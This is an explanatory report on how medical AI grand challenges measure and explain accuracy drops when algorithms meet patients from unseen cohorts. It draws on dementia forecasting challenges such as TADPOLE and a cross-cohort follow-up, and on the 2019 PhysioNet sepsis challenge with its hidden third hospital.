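# Designing grand challenges that measure and explain performance drops on unseen cohorts

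## Why algorithms are tested on patients from elsewhere

A grand challenge is an open competition in which organisers score many teams' algorithms on the same hidden test data. In medicine the task is usually to interpret an image or a patient record, for example to outline a tumour or flag an infection. Researchers have run such competitions for about two decades and treat the results as evidence of which methods work. A challenge can also measure how much accuracy algorithms lose on an unseen cohort and help explain why. A cohort is a group of patients recruited and examined under one set of conditions, such as in one study or at one hospital, and it is "unseen" if none of its data were used to train the algorithm.

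### How a grand challenge runs

*BIAS* (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019), a guideline for reporting these competitions, describes the usual sequence. Organisers release training cases with reference annotations (the answers, typically from experts), and teams spend weeks or months building algorithms from them. Some challenges add a validation phase with a provisional leaderboard. In the test phase, teams either process unlabelled test cases themselves and return the results, or submit the algorithm in a container, a packaged program that the organisers run on data the participants never see. The organisers compare each answer with the reference, compute a metric, and use its values to rank the algorithms.

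Container submission became the norm fairly recently. Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) found in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* that participants submitted only results in more than 70% of competition tasks each year until 2021, whereas in 2023 they submitted the algorithm or its code in 75% of tasks. Grand Challenge, a non-profit platform for which Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands is responsible, runs submitted algorithms on secret test data. This helps with testing on unseen cohorts because a hospital that cannot release its records may still be able to let organisers run programs on them.

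*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, the RARE25 challenge. Teams had to spot early cancerous change in endoscope images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet lining that raises the risk of cancer. The organisers released 3,095 labelled training images from two Dutch centres. For three months, each team could submit to the validation leaderboard once a day, a limit meant to stop teams from tuning their methods to the validation images. Each team then had one attempt at a hidden test set of more than 25,000 images. The validation and test images came from 12 centres. Of the 20 teams that submitted during development, 11 finished.

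### Why a random split is not enough

Most developers use a test that is much easier to run. They take one dataset, set aside a random share of the patients, train the algorithm on the rest and score it on the patients they set aside. This shows whether the algorithm has only memorised its training cases or has learnt something general about that dataset. Gao, in *Exploring Model Generalizability*, calls this narrow generalisation, as opposed to the broad generalisation an algorithm needs where the data look different.

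A random split gives the training and test sets the same scanners, referral habits and annotators. If an algorithm relies on a quirk of the local scanner, its score does not drop, because the test images share the quirk. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that developers also reuse the same held-out patients through many rounds of improvement, which leaks information about those patients into the algorithm and makes its score unrealistic.

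*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets in which training and test data differ as they do in practice. For one dataset, the researchers trained models to recognise tumour in small patches of lymph-node tissue from three Dutch hospitals. Accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from those hospitals and 70.3% on patches from another hospital, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison somewhat favours the original hospitals, because the held-out patches came from the same slides as the training patches and the researchers chose the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive. Still, a developer who tested only on patches from the original hospitals would not have seen the drop.

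### What changes between hospitals

A distribution shift is any difference between training data and test data. Castro and colleagues classify these shifts by cause, and four kinds matter most here.

Acquisition shift comes from differences in equipment and processing. For example, a research group might develop an algorithm on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine, while the clinic that wants to use it has an ordinary 1.5-tesla machine.

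Case mix changes when patients differ in age, type of disease or severity of illness. For example, a research group may have recruited mostly older people, while the clinic sees younger ones, whose brains differ in size and appearance. According to Castro and colleagues, a change in the population alone need not make a predictor invalid, provided the training data covered the full range of patients. The average score can still fall because the clinic sees a larger share of difficult cases.

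A change in prevalence, the share of cases that have the condition, can sharply lower one performance metric and leave another unchanged. RARE25's training set held about 19 normal images for every image with early cancer, but the organisers scored the algorithms at a ratio of 100 to one, which is closer to routine surveillance. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the normal images. At the training ratio, about a third of the images it flags have cancer, but at 100 to one, only about 8% do. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, would stay the same because it does not depend on the ratio of positive to negative cases.

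Differences in labelling are easy to forget. Senior radiologists at one centre and trainees at another may label the same scan differently, or two hospitals may use different grading scales. An algorithm then scores lower because the reference labels differ. Castro and colleagues see no clear technical remedy for this, and suggest that part of the data may need relabelling.

Different kinds of dataset shift need different repairs. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that methods which work against acquisition shift fail under prevalence shift, and proposes a way to identify which has occurred. But data from a new hospital tend to show several kinds of shift at once.

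### Splitting the drop in two

The performance drop is an algorithm's score on new patients from a seen cohort minus its score on an unseen cohort, in the metric's own units. Measuring it requires a reference test set of held-out patients from a seen cohort, scored in the same way as the unseen cohort. Without this reference, a poor score at a new hospital does not show that performance dropped, because the algorithm might have scored just as poorly on new patients from a seen cohort.

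Even a properly measured drop mixes two things. Write A→B for "trained on A, tested on B", and suppose that an algorithm scores 0.90 at home (A→A) and 0.78 at the new hospital (A→B). The drop is 0.12. But perhaps hospital B's patients are harder for any algorithm, including one that has learnt from them. To find out, train the same kind of algorithm on some of B's patients and test it on others (B→B). Say it scores 0.84. Then

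(A→A − A→B) = (A→A − B→B) + (B→B − A→B)

0.12 = 0.06 + 0.06

The first term is the new cohort's greater difficulty, and the second is the loss from transfer. Here both are 0.06. Training on data from B could recover the second but would not reduce the first.

The two terms can also cancel. If B's patients were easier, with B→B at 0.96 and A→B at 0.90, the raw drop would be zero, but the algorithm would still be losing 0.06 through transfer. An unchanged score at a new hospital therefore doesn't rule out a transfer loss.

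This assumes comparable training sets. If A supplied 2,000 patients and B supplied 200, the B→B score of 0.84 is too low, because that algorithm had less data to learn from. With 2,000 patients it might have reached 0.88, and the drop would then split into 0.02 for difficulty and 0.10 for transfer. Worse labels or less careful tuning at B would bias the split in the same direction.

Koh and colleagues treat the choice of baseline as central to measuring the performance drop. The common baseline, A→A, trains and tests on A. It is convenient because the same trained model can then be tested on B, but it does not control for how hard the test cases are. They prefer B→B, or "test-to-test", which trains and tests on B. They could not use it for any of their ten datasets because none had enough labelled data from B to match the size of the original training set. Their compromise, "mixed-to-test",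 adds some of B's cases to the training data, generally in place of some of A's, and tests on the rest of B. Pooling A and B and splitting them randomly is simpler, but it no longer tests on B alone. They accept A→A when many sites, such as 323 wildlife cameras, are randomly split between training and test, because neither set should then be harder on average. Medical challenges seldom include that many hospitals.

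Their wheat dataset shows the split on real data. Models learn to find wheat heads in field photographs from Europe and are tested on photographs from North America and Australia. Accuracy was 77.1% on European fields and 49.6% on half of the overseas images. When the researchers replaced some of the European training images with the other half, accuracy on the same overseas test images rose to 63.3%. Of the 27.5-point drop, roughly 13.8 points reflect harder fields and 13.7 reflect transfer to a new region. The transfer share may be larger, because a model trained on both regions can do worse on each than a model trained on that region alone.

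With the tumour patches, moving one of the new hospital's ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. At least half of the accuracy drop at the new hospital therefore seems to have been transfer loss, though results varied a good deal between training runs.

Splitting a drop does not explain it. In the wheat data, the transfer loss ranged from 1.2 points at a Canadian site to 31.0 in one session in Arizona. Four sessions in Kansas differed mainly in the plants' growth stage and all lost about 20 points or more, so growth stage was probably not the main cause. The site clearly mattered, but wheat variety and camera type varied with it, and Koh and colleagues could not say which was responsible. These factors are confounded, and later analysis cannot fully separate them if one never varies without the other in the data.

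### How large the drops have been

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) is the best-known count of how often medical imaging algorithms perform worse on outside data. It covers papers published between January 2015 and April 2021 that tested a diagnostic algorithm on both the developers' own data and outside data. The search found 83 such studies, out of 6,018 papers according to Gao, reporting 86 algorithms. Performance was lower on the outside data for 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%). The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of the 86 (49%), and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

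Later reviews also found drops in performance. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) examined CT and MRI studies from 2022 to mid-2025 and found a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. Only six studies met its criteria, too few to show that the problem has shrunk. In intensive care, a January 2025 meta-analysis, *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found an average fall in AUC of 0.037 at new hospitals, with individual results ranging from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391.

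These are all raw drops, which combine the effects of difficulty and transfer. This may partly explain why some algorithms appeared to improve on outside data, although Yu and colleagues also warn of leaked test data and unrepresentative samples. The reviews also provide little evidence about causes. Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics associated with a larger drop and found none, perhaps because every study had its own disease, metric and outside hospital. In one of the six later studies, a neck fracture detector's specificity, the share of patients without fractures it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70% in a new group of trauma patients. Those patients were older, and the scans may also have differed in quality, so the cause is uncertain.

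A grand challenge removes some of this confusion by testing many algorithms on the same cohorts with the same metric. A 2021 review of machine-learning competitions in dementia research called for challenges designed to study the performance drop on unseen cohorts and its causes directly.

### Whose patients the challenges contain

A challenge's results depend on which patients supplied the data. The BIAS guideline asks organisers to distinguish the target cohort, the people on whom the algorithm would eventually be used, from the challenge cohort, the people whose data the challenge uses. Maier-Hein and colleagues give the example of a tool meant for healthy people who attend screening in Germany but tested on data from healthy white men who volunteered for a study. The cohorts may also differ in equipment (many scanners versus one) or in the proportion of malignant cases. Even a carefully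 guarded hidden test set drawn from the same volunteers would reveal little about how the algorithm would perform on people at the screening clinic.

Reinke and colleagues examined how representative the data were in 241 biomedical imaging challenges held between 2018 and 2023. The challenges contained 458 tasks, which are sub-problems with their own assessments. Two screeners from a team of 30 independently reviewed each challenge's public documents, and a senior screener settled disagreements. The United States supplied data for 70% of tasks, China for 16%, Germany for 13%, South America for 1.3% and Africa for 1.0%. The median task used data from one centre and two imaging devices.

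That median of one centre matters most for unseen cohorts, because a task whose patients all come from one hospital cannot measure a performance drop between hospitals. The study stops at 2023, so it misses newer designs such as RARE25.

Explaining a drop also requires dataset factors, which are recorded properties of a cohort, patient or image that might account for it, such as scanner vendor or lesion size. Reinke and colleagues found that the documents did not name the acquisition devices for 43% of tasks or describe the study population for 41%. The documents included the sex distribution for 30% of tasks and a sufficiently detailed age distribution for 5%. Some organisers may have recorded these details without publishing them, but if patients' ages were never recorded, it is impossible to check whether age explains the drop.

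## Dementia forecasts tested beyond one research cohort

Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Ten years of image analysis and machine learning competitions in dementia*, cite estimates that 60% to 90% of articles on machine learning for Alzheimer's disease use data from a single cohort, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). This American study has followed older people since the early 2000s with brain scans, memory tests and clinical examinations, and its data are available to outside researchers. Bron and colleagues suspect that the best scores on ADNI data overstate how well algorithms would do in a clinic.

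### Seven challenges, four of them using ADNI

Their review covers seven grand challenges held between 2012 and 2019, four of which used ADNI. The organisers of the MCI Neuroimaging challenge and TADPOLE took both the training and the test data from ADNI. In the Alzheimer's Disease Big Data DREAM Challenge and CADDementia, teams could train on ADNI, but the test patients came from elsewhere.

One DREAM task was to estimate a person's score on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory and thinking, from an MRI scan. Teams trained their algorithms on 628 people from ADNI, and the organisers tested them on 182 people from another study, AddNeuroMed. The other two tasks used genetic and clinical data, with test patients from a third source, ROS/MAP. Accuracy was modest throughout. In one task, identifying healthy people with signs of amyloid (a protein linked to Alzheimer's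 disease), no algorithm beat chance. DREAM had no test set of held-out ADNI patients, so its results cannot show whether the algorithms failed to transfer or the data held too little information for anyone to succeed. Teams also had some chance to adapt to the new cohorts, because the public leaderboard used part of the test data and allowed 50 or 100 tries, depending on the task.

CADDementia asked teams to sort 354 MRI scans from two Dutch hospitals and one in Porto into three groups: Alzheimer's disease, normal cognition, and mild cognitive impairment (MCI), meaning problems with memory or thinking that fall short of dementia. Fifteen teams entered 29 algorithms. Most trained on ADNI, on a similar Australian cohort called AIBL, or on both, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Neuroradiology*, a review of imaging competitions. *Standardized evaluation of algorithms for computer-aided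 diagnosis of dementia* (2015) reports that the best algorithm classified 63.0% of the scans correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. The result was sobering at the time, but it doesn't measure a drop in performance because there was no reference test set from ADNI. The test cohort also wasn't strictly unseen, since the organisers gave every team 30 labelled scans from the same three hospitals.

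Most organisers commented on which kinds of data or model seemed to work well. None supported these comments with a full statistical analysis of the factors behind performance, and Bron and colleagues conclude that the challenge designs and the number of submissions would not have supported one. Mixed models, which account for results clustered by patient or algorithm, are one option for such an analysis, but any method needs a large test set and many algorithms. The challenges had between 69 and 1,762 test subjects, and one drew only nine teams.

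An analyst with a single unseen cohort can check whether age matters, because its patients differ in age. But they may all share the same country, recruitment policy and diagnostic habits. A cohort of 1,762 people would then provide only one example of each, and adding more patients like them would not show whether those factors matter.

Bron and colleagues want future challenges to study the drop in performance on unseen cohorts and its causes, including characteristics of the datasets and algorithms. They also recommend submitting algorithms as software containers, an approach no dementia challenge had used when they wrote.

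### TADPOLE's test on future visits

TADPOLE, short for The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution, asked for forecasts rather than diagnoses. Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues (2020), in *The Alzheimer’s Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge*, describe 92 algorithms from 33 teams. For each person and each month over five years, teams had to forecast three things:

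- the clinical diagnosis (normal, MCI or Alzheimer's disease);
- the score on ADAS-Cog13, a test of cognition used in drug trials;
- the volume of the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that widen as brain tissue shrinks.

The organisers set a deadline for forecasts and tested them on data collected afterwards, because anyone can apply for ADNI data and simply hiding part of them was not possible. The test set consisted of visits by 219 ADNI participants after 1 January 2018.

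For diagnosis, the winning team, Frog, reached a multiclass AUC (the ordinary AUC extended to three diagnoses) of 0.931, against 0.846 for the best simple benchmark. For ventricle volume, the team EMC1 had the lowest average error, 0.41% of the volume inside the skull, against 0.56% for the best benchmark. For ADAS-Cog13 scores, no team beat a check on luck in which the organisers added random noise to each person's last known score, repeated this 100 times and kept the best result. That result had an average error of 4.52 points, against 4.70 for the best team. Averaging all the teams' forecasts did better than both, with an error of 3.75.

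TADPOLE's organisers also came closest to the factor analysis that Bron and colleagues wanted. They labelled each submission with 21 attributes, such as "uses a neural network", and fitted a linear model to see which attributes went with better scores. Algorithms that used spinal fluid measurements or diffusion MRI tended to forecast diagnosis better. But with fewer than 50 submissions for 21 attributes, most effects were not statistically significant, and Marinescu and colleagues urge caution. Even a much larger analysis would not have explained a drop between cohorts, because the attributes described algorithms, not patients or hospitals.

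The challenge didn't include a new cohort, so it couldn't measure a performance drop on one. Waiting for future data protects very well against leaks, since not even the organisers knew the answers when teams submitted. But all 219 people were already in ADNI, and teams had their earlier records. The later visits belonged to the same study, with the same recruitment and largely harmonised scanning, so an algorithm could still rely on a quirk of ADNI, as it could with a random split. The main change was time. People with normal cognition averaged 78 years of age in the test set and 74 in the training set. Marinescu and colleagues think this difference may have biased some forecasts, but it is a different kind of change from the one an algorithm meets at an unfamiliar hospital.

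The organisers ran small checks on AIBL and on patients from a drug trial. They considered further testing hard because few outside cohorts have comparable measurements and follow-up, and extra test sets would have given teams more work.

### Five algorithms in three new cohorts

*Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that fewer than 3% of published Alzheimer's prediction studies properly validate their models on external data. The most informative external test for TADPOLE came six years after the challenge announced its winners. In *Cross‐Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) trained five algorithms on ADNI and tested them on 2,312 people with 13,200 time points in three other cohorts: AIBL in Australia (402 people), MACC, from a memory clinic population in Singapore (650),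 and OASIS in the United States (1,260).

Three of the algorithms were versions of Frog. The original reduces each patient's history to a fixed list of features, such as the latest, highest and lowest value of each measurement and its recent rate of change. It feeds these to 15 separate sets of decision trees, one for each combination of target and forecast window (0 to 8 months ahead, 8 to 15 months, and so on). The second version drops the windows, and the third, L2C-FNN, replaces all the trees with one neural network that predicts all the targets together. Of the other two algorithms, MinimalRNN is a neural network that processes a patient's visits in order, and AD-Map fits an S-shaped curve to each measurement and adjusts its timing and speed to the patient.

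Zhang and colleagues built a proper reference test set from the 2,111 ADNI participants. They divided the participants into 20 groups, trained on 18, tuned on one and tested on the last, then rotated the groups until everyone had been a test patient once. In all four cohorts, the algorithms received the first half of each test patient's visits and forecast the second half. MMSE replaced ADAS-Cog13, which some of the cohorts lacked.

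| Target | Algorithm | ADNI | AIBL | MACC | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (multiclass AUC, higher is better) | Original Frog | 0.942 | 0.889 | 0.960 | 0.702 |
| | Frog without windows | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.746 |
| | L2C-FNN | 0.946 | 0.911 | 0.958 | 0.794 |
| | MinimalRNN | 0.916 | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.739 |
| | AD-Map | 0.847 | 0.839 | 0.835 | 0.743 |
| MMSE (average error in points, lower is better) | Original Frog | 1.896 | 1.595 | 2.891 | 1.787 |
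| | Frog without windows | 1.875 | 1.752 | 2.979 | 1.718 |
| | L2C-FNN | 1.824 | 1.314 | 2.696 | 1.526 |
| | MinimalRNN | 1.899 | 1.406 | 2.965 | 1.688 |
| | AD-Map | 1.976 | 1.379 | 2.489 | 1.569 |
| Ventricles (average error in thousandths of skull volume, lower is better) | Original Frog | 1.796 | 2.310 | 3.858 | 4.652 |
| | Frog without windows | 1.768 | 2.057 | 3.029 | 4.044 |
| | L2C-FNN | 1.884 | 2.124 | 2.541 | 4.133 |
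| | MinimalRNN | 1.928 | 2.311 | 3.260 | 5.625 |
| | AD-Map | 1.993 | 2.144 | 2.749 | 3.887 |

How hard a cohort was depended on what was being forecast. In MACC, all three versions of Frog forecast diagnosis slightly better than in ADNI, but every algorithm's MMSE error rose. In OASIS, the original Frog's AUC for diagnosis fell by 0.240, but every algorithm's MMSE error was lower than in ADNI.

MMSE errors were probably lower in AIBL and OASIS because those participants' scores were easier to predict. At the first visit, 79% of AIBL participants had normal cognition, compared with 35% in ADNI, and healthy people's scores tend to stay near the top of the scale. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) reports a similar gain for newer models, whose predicted MMSE scores all correlated more strongly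 with actual scores in AIBL than in ADNI. Having easier scores to predict could mask a loss of accuracy from moving the models to new cohorts. Zhang and colleagues could not check for such a loss because they trained no models on the new cohorts.

The ranking of the algorithms also changed. In ADNI, all five were about equally good at forecasting MMSE and ventricle volume, and AD-Map was clearly the worst at diagnosis. In the new cohorts, AD-Map was the best at MMSE in MACC and tied for first in OASIS, but it stayed near the bottom for diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues ranked the algorithms for each target in each cohort and added up the nine ranks, so the best possible total was 9. L2C-FNN had 11, Frog without windows 19, AD-Map 20 and MinimalRNN 25. The original Frog, which had won TADPOLE, came last with 27.

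The first two versions of Frog differ only in whether they use forecast windows. They score almost the same in ADNI, but the version without windows has a higher AUC in OASIS (0.746 versus 0.702) and a lower ventricle error in all three new cohorts. A test within ADNI would not have exposed this difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the best windows differ between datasets, and that splitting the training data among windows leaves less for each model. L2C-FNN's lead is a little less certain, because its designers also held the external data, which a grand challenge would have kept hidden from them.

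#### Number of visits and forecast horizon

Zhang and colleagues then varied how much history the algorithms received, from one visit up to four in OASIS, three in MACC and two in AIBL. They kept the same people within each cohort, so any change in score had to come from the extra visits. Forecasts generally improved with more visits. L2C-FNN matched or beat the other algorithms at nearly every length of history. The two exceptions were ventricle forecasts from a single visit, where AD-Map did better in MACC and Frog without windows did better in OASIS.

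All five algorithms became less accurate the further ahead they forecast, up to six years. MinimalRNN fell further behind L2C-FNN with each year, perhaps because it builds each forecast on its previous one and so accumulates errors. AD-Map was better than L2C-FNN at forecasting MMSE in MACC for the first two years.

The forecast horizon might also explain part of the drop in OASIS, where follow-up averaged 7.8 years, compared with 4.5 in ADNI. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot confirm it, because their year-by-year breakdown covers only the external cohorts and so cannot compare OASIS with ADNI at the same horizon. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026) has a similar mismatch. Its progression models reached an AUC of 0.768 in OASIS, but the researchers had to judge progression there at each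 person's next visit instead of at a fixed three years, so the task changed along with the cohort.

### From ADNI to Dutch memory clinics

In an earlier study, *Cross-Cohort Generalizability of Deep and Conventional Machine Learning for MRI-based Diagnosis*, Bron, Klein and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on MRI scans of 336 people with Alzheimer's disease and 520 controls from ADNI, a research cohort. They then tested the classifiers on patients who had sought help at the memory clinics of eight Dutch university hospitals, using data from the Parelsnoer collection. The test data covered 199 people with Alzheimer's disease and, as controls, 138 people who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment.

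The study compared a support vector machine, a conventional method, with a deep convolutional network. Both performed best on scans processed to map grey matter density. On these maps, the support vector machine's AUC fell from 0.940 in ADNI to 0.896 in the Dutch cohort, and the deep network's fell from 0.933 to 0.876.

The researchers also applied the same classifiers, without retraining, to the harder problem of predicting which people with MCI would develop dementia. The ADNI data included 231 people who did so within three years and 628 who did not, while the Dutch cohort had only 48 and 91. The conventional method's score fell from 0.756 in ADNI to 0.665 in the Dutch cohort, and the deep network's fell from 0.742 to 0.702. The 95% confidence intervals in the Dutch cohort were wide (0.576 to 0.760 for the conventional method and 0.624 to 0.786 for the deep network), and the two methods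 did not differ significantly, so these results don't show that either transferred better.

Bron and colleagues call the drop minor and point to similarities between the studies, including that both used several centres and the same formal criteria for Alzheimer's disease. There were more differences. Scanning protocols varied more in the Dutch cohort. ADNI admitted people using strict cut-offs on cognitive scores, and the Dutch clinics did not. ADNI's MCI group was limited to people with memory problems, while the Dutch group was broader. The time allowed for dementia to develop was three years in ADNI and between one and five years in the Dutch cohort.

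### Which causes the studies can separate

#### Missing measurements

Missing measurements are the easiest cause to test, because researchers can remove data on purpose. In an early version of this experiment, some TADPOLE teams forecast outcomes for the same people a second time, using only their latest visit, with fewer variables and with an MRI for only a quarter of them. The best diagnosis score fell only from 0.931 to 0.905, but EMC1's fell from 0.898 to 0.705, and its ventricle error nearly doubled, from 0.41% to 0.80%. Since the patients and outcomes were the same, the losses came from the missing information.

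Zhang and colleagues suspect that missing scans caused the large ventricle errors in OASIS, where 72% of time points had no MRI, compared with 39% in ADNI. Among OASIS participants with at least one value for every measurement, L2C-FNN's ventricle error was 1.985, close to its 1.884 in ADNI and less than half the 4.133 for the whole cohort. When the researchers deleted the scans, the error rose to 10.288. These participants may differ from the rest in other ways, but missing scans probably account for most of the drop in accuracy between ADNI and OASIS. They do not explain the MMSE errors in MACC, where L2C-FNN did about as badly on people with at least one value for every measurement (2.672) as on everyone (2.696).

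Other studies have been less able to isolate this cause. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports a clear drop in performance from ADNI to OASIS. OASIS lacks some of ADNI's cognitive measures, so the researchers filled the gaps with ADNI averages. The cohorts also differed in their mix of diagnoses and their MRI measurements, so the effects of these differences can't be separated. Deleting the same cognitive measures from ADNI's test patients would show how much of the drop comes from the gaps alone.

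#### Scanners

The deletion experiment also gives indirect evidence that scanner differences explain little of L2C-FNN's 0.152 drop for diagnosis in OASIS. Removing MRI had little or no effect on the algorithm's diagnosis forecasts in any of the three cohorts. If unfamiliar scanners had been making those forecasts worse, removing the scans should have improved them.

Ventricle forecasts depend heavily on MRI, so the scanner used could affect them, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare results by scanner. Bron and colleagues did not either, although they list 11 scanning protocols on machines from three manufacturers in the Dutch data. Most of these protocols covered fewer than 75 people, spread over several diagnoses.

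#### Age and severity

MACC participants were on average 72.7 years old at their first visit and ADNI participants 73.3, so a difference in average age can hardly explain the larger MMSE errors in MACC. Greater impairment is a better explanation, since the average MMSE score at the first visit was 21.6 in MACC and 27.4 in ADNI. Zhang and colleagues consider this the likely reason. OASIS participants were about four years younger than ADNI participants, but they were also healthier, had fewer scans and stayed in the study longer, so the published comparison cannot isolate the effect of age.

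In the Dutch study, age may have made the drop look smaller than it was. ADNI's controls and Alzheimer's patients had similar average ages, 74 and 75, but in the Dutch cohort the controls averaged 63 and the patients 73. Brains shrink with age, so a classifier could have told many of the Dutch patients and controls apart from age-related shrinkage alone. Comparing patients with controls of similar age would have tested this, but the 138 controls may have included too few older people.

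#### Diagnostic practice

Differences in diagnostic practice are the hardest to separate from real differences between patients. At the first visit, 47% of ADNI participants had a diagnosis of MCI, compared with 2% (27 of 1,260) in OASIS. OASIS may have recruited few people with MCI, or its clinicians may have used the label sparingly. If they used it sparingly, a forecast of MCI could count as wrong for an OASIS patient whom ADNI's clinicians would have diagnosed with MCI.

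The type of dementia also differed. Of the 187 people in OASIS who had dementia at the first visit, 134 had a form other than Alzheimer's disease. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with Alzheimer's dementia only and reached similar conclusions about which algorithms did best, but this did not test how clinicians applied the MCI label. The Dutch study used the same formal criteria in both cohorts but also relied on each cohort's own clinical diagnoses. None of the seven challenges in the review by Bron and colleagues reported how often clinicians agreed on a diagnosis. To separate differences in diagnostic practice from differences between patients, one panel of clinicians would need to diagnose a sample from both cohorts without knowing which cohort each person came from.

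## Sepsis alarms tested at a hidden hospital

Zhang and colleagues compared five dementia algorithms across cohorts. The 2019 PhysioNet challenge compared 88 sepsis algorithms. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues and organs. PhysioNet, an online resource for medical recordings and software, runs a challenge every year with the conference Computing in Cardiology.

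*Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes a challenge that used intensive-care records from three American hospital systems, each with its own electronic record system. Teams trained their algorithms on 40,336 public records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (hospital A) and Emory University Hospital (hospital B). The organisers kept back the records of more than 22,000 other patients from A, B and a third, unnamed hospital system (C), which supplied no training data. Each record held up to 40 measurements for every hour of the stay, such as heart rate and blood test results, and the organisers deliberately left gaps and errors in place. Teams submitted their algorithms in containers and could try ten entries on A's test patients, but the organisers ran only one entry per team on the full test set.

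The hidden patients at A and B were reference test sets, so this challenge could measure a performance drop.

### The utility score

For every hour of every stay, an algorithm had to raise an alarm or not. If the patient later developed sepsis, an alarm earned points from 12 hours before onset until 3 hours after it, and the most points at 6 hours before. Failing to raise one cost points from 6 hours before onset, and the cost grew with each hour. Alarms more than 12 hours early cost a little, and so did every alarm for a patient who never developed sepsis. The organisers added up the points and rescaled them:

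score = (total − total with no alarms) / (best possible total − total with no alarms)

A perfect algorithm scores 1, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0.

Suppose, using made-up values, that raising no alarms for one septic patient loses 9 points and perfectly timed alarms gain 6. An algorithm raises its alarms rather late and gets 0 points for this patient. It also raises 60 hourly false alarms for other patients and loses 0.05 points for each, or 3 points in total. Its score is (−3 + 9) / (6 + 9) = 0.40. At a hospital with four times as many non-septic patients for each septic one, the same false-alarm rate produces 240 false alarms. The algorithm then loses 12 points, and its score falls to (−12 + 9) / 15 = −0.20. It still distinguishes septic from non-septic patients equally well, but using it at the second hospital is worse than raising no alarms.

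### Most algorithms did worse than no alarms at all

*Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020) lists the scores of all 88 algorithms. The table shows the five official leaders, the best unofficial entry (SailOcean) and three others that did comparatively well at hospital C.

| Team | Overall | A | B | C | Drop from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I get your signature? | 0.360 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.556 |
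| Sepsyd | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.451 |
| Separatrix | 0.339 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.568 |
| FlyingBubble | 0.337 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.576 |
| CTL-Team | 0.337 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.495 |
| SailOcean (unofficial) | 0.364 | 0.430 | 0.422 | −0.048 | 0.478 |
| RadAsadi | 0.323 | 0.382 | 0.335 | 0.048 | 0.334 |
| Organisers' example | 0.159 | 0.220 | 0.099 | 0.044 | 0.176 |
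| CIS2216 | 0.155 | 0.156 | 0.136 | 0.193 | −0.037 |

At hospital C, 74 of the 88 algorithms scored below zero, including all the leaders. The organisers' example, a simple regression model meant to show teams how to submit, scored higher there than all of the top five. CIS2216 had the best score at C but did poorly elsewhere. RadAsadi came closest to doing well everywhere.

A negative score at C did not stop the winner because, judging by the published scores, C carried only about 13% of the weight in the overall result. To reward transfer to new hospitals, an organiser would have to weight the hidden hospital more heavily or rank entries on it separately.

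These results come from 2019 methods, which ranged from simple regression to deep neural networks, so newer models might do better.

### Testing whether a ranking transfers

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Reyna, Josef and colleagues found a correlation of 0.949 between utility scores at A and B, but −0.033 between A and C and 0.013 between B and C. A team's rank at the two familiar hospitals, A and B, was therefore almost no help in predicting its rank at C.

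Some disagreement between rankings is normal even without a new hospital. In *Is the winner really the best?*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 56 image-outlining tasks from challenges held in 2015, ranking the teams again on repeated random samples of the test cases. With the Dice score, which measures the overlap between a predicted and a reference outline, the winner's first place was stable in only 21% of the tasks. In one task, leaving out a single test case could have put any of 67% of the losing teams first, depending on the case. Changing the metric or the annotator also changed rankings. Switching between two versions of one distance metric moved an algorithm from last of ten to first.

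A test of transfer therefore has to separate the effect of a new hospital from ordinary instability. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2019), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, recommend the bootstrap for checking a single ranking, and it extends naturally to two cohorts:

1. Score every algorithm on both cohorts and calculate the rank correlation.
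2. Draw patients at random from each cohort, with replacement, until each sample is as large as the original. Draw whole patients, because the hours of one stay resemble each other.
3. Rank the algorithms on the new samples and calculate the correlation again.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or so. The middle 95% of the results form an interval.
5. Do the same for two seen cohorts, or for two halves of one, to find out how high the correlation gets when nobody has changed the hospital.

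The interval reflects only the uncertainty due to which patients were in the test. Resampling patients from C cannot show how much the result might have differed if the organisers had hidden another hospital.

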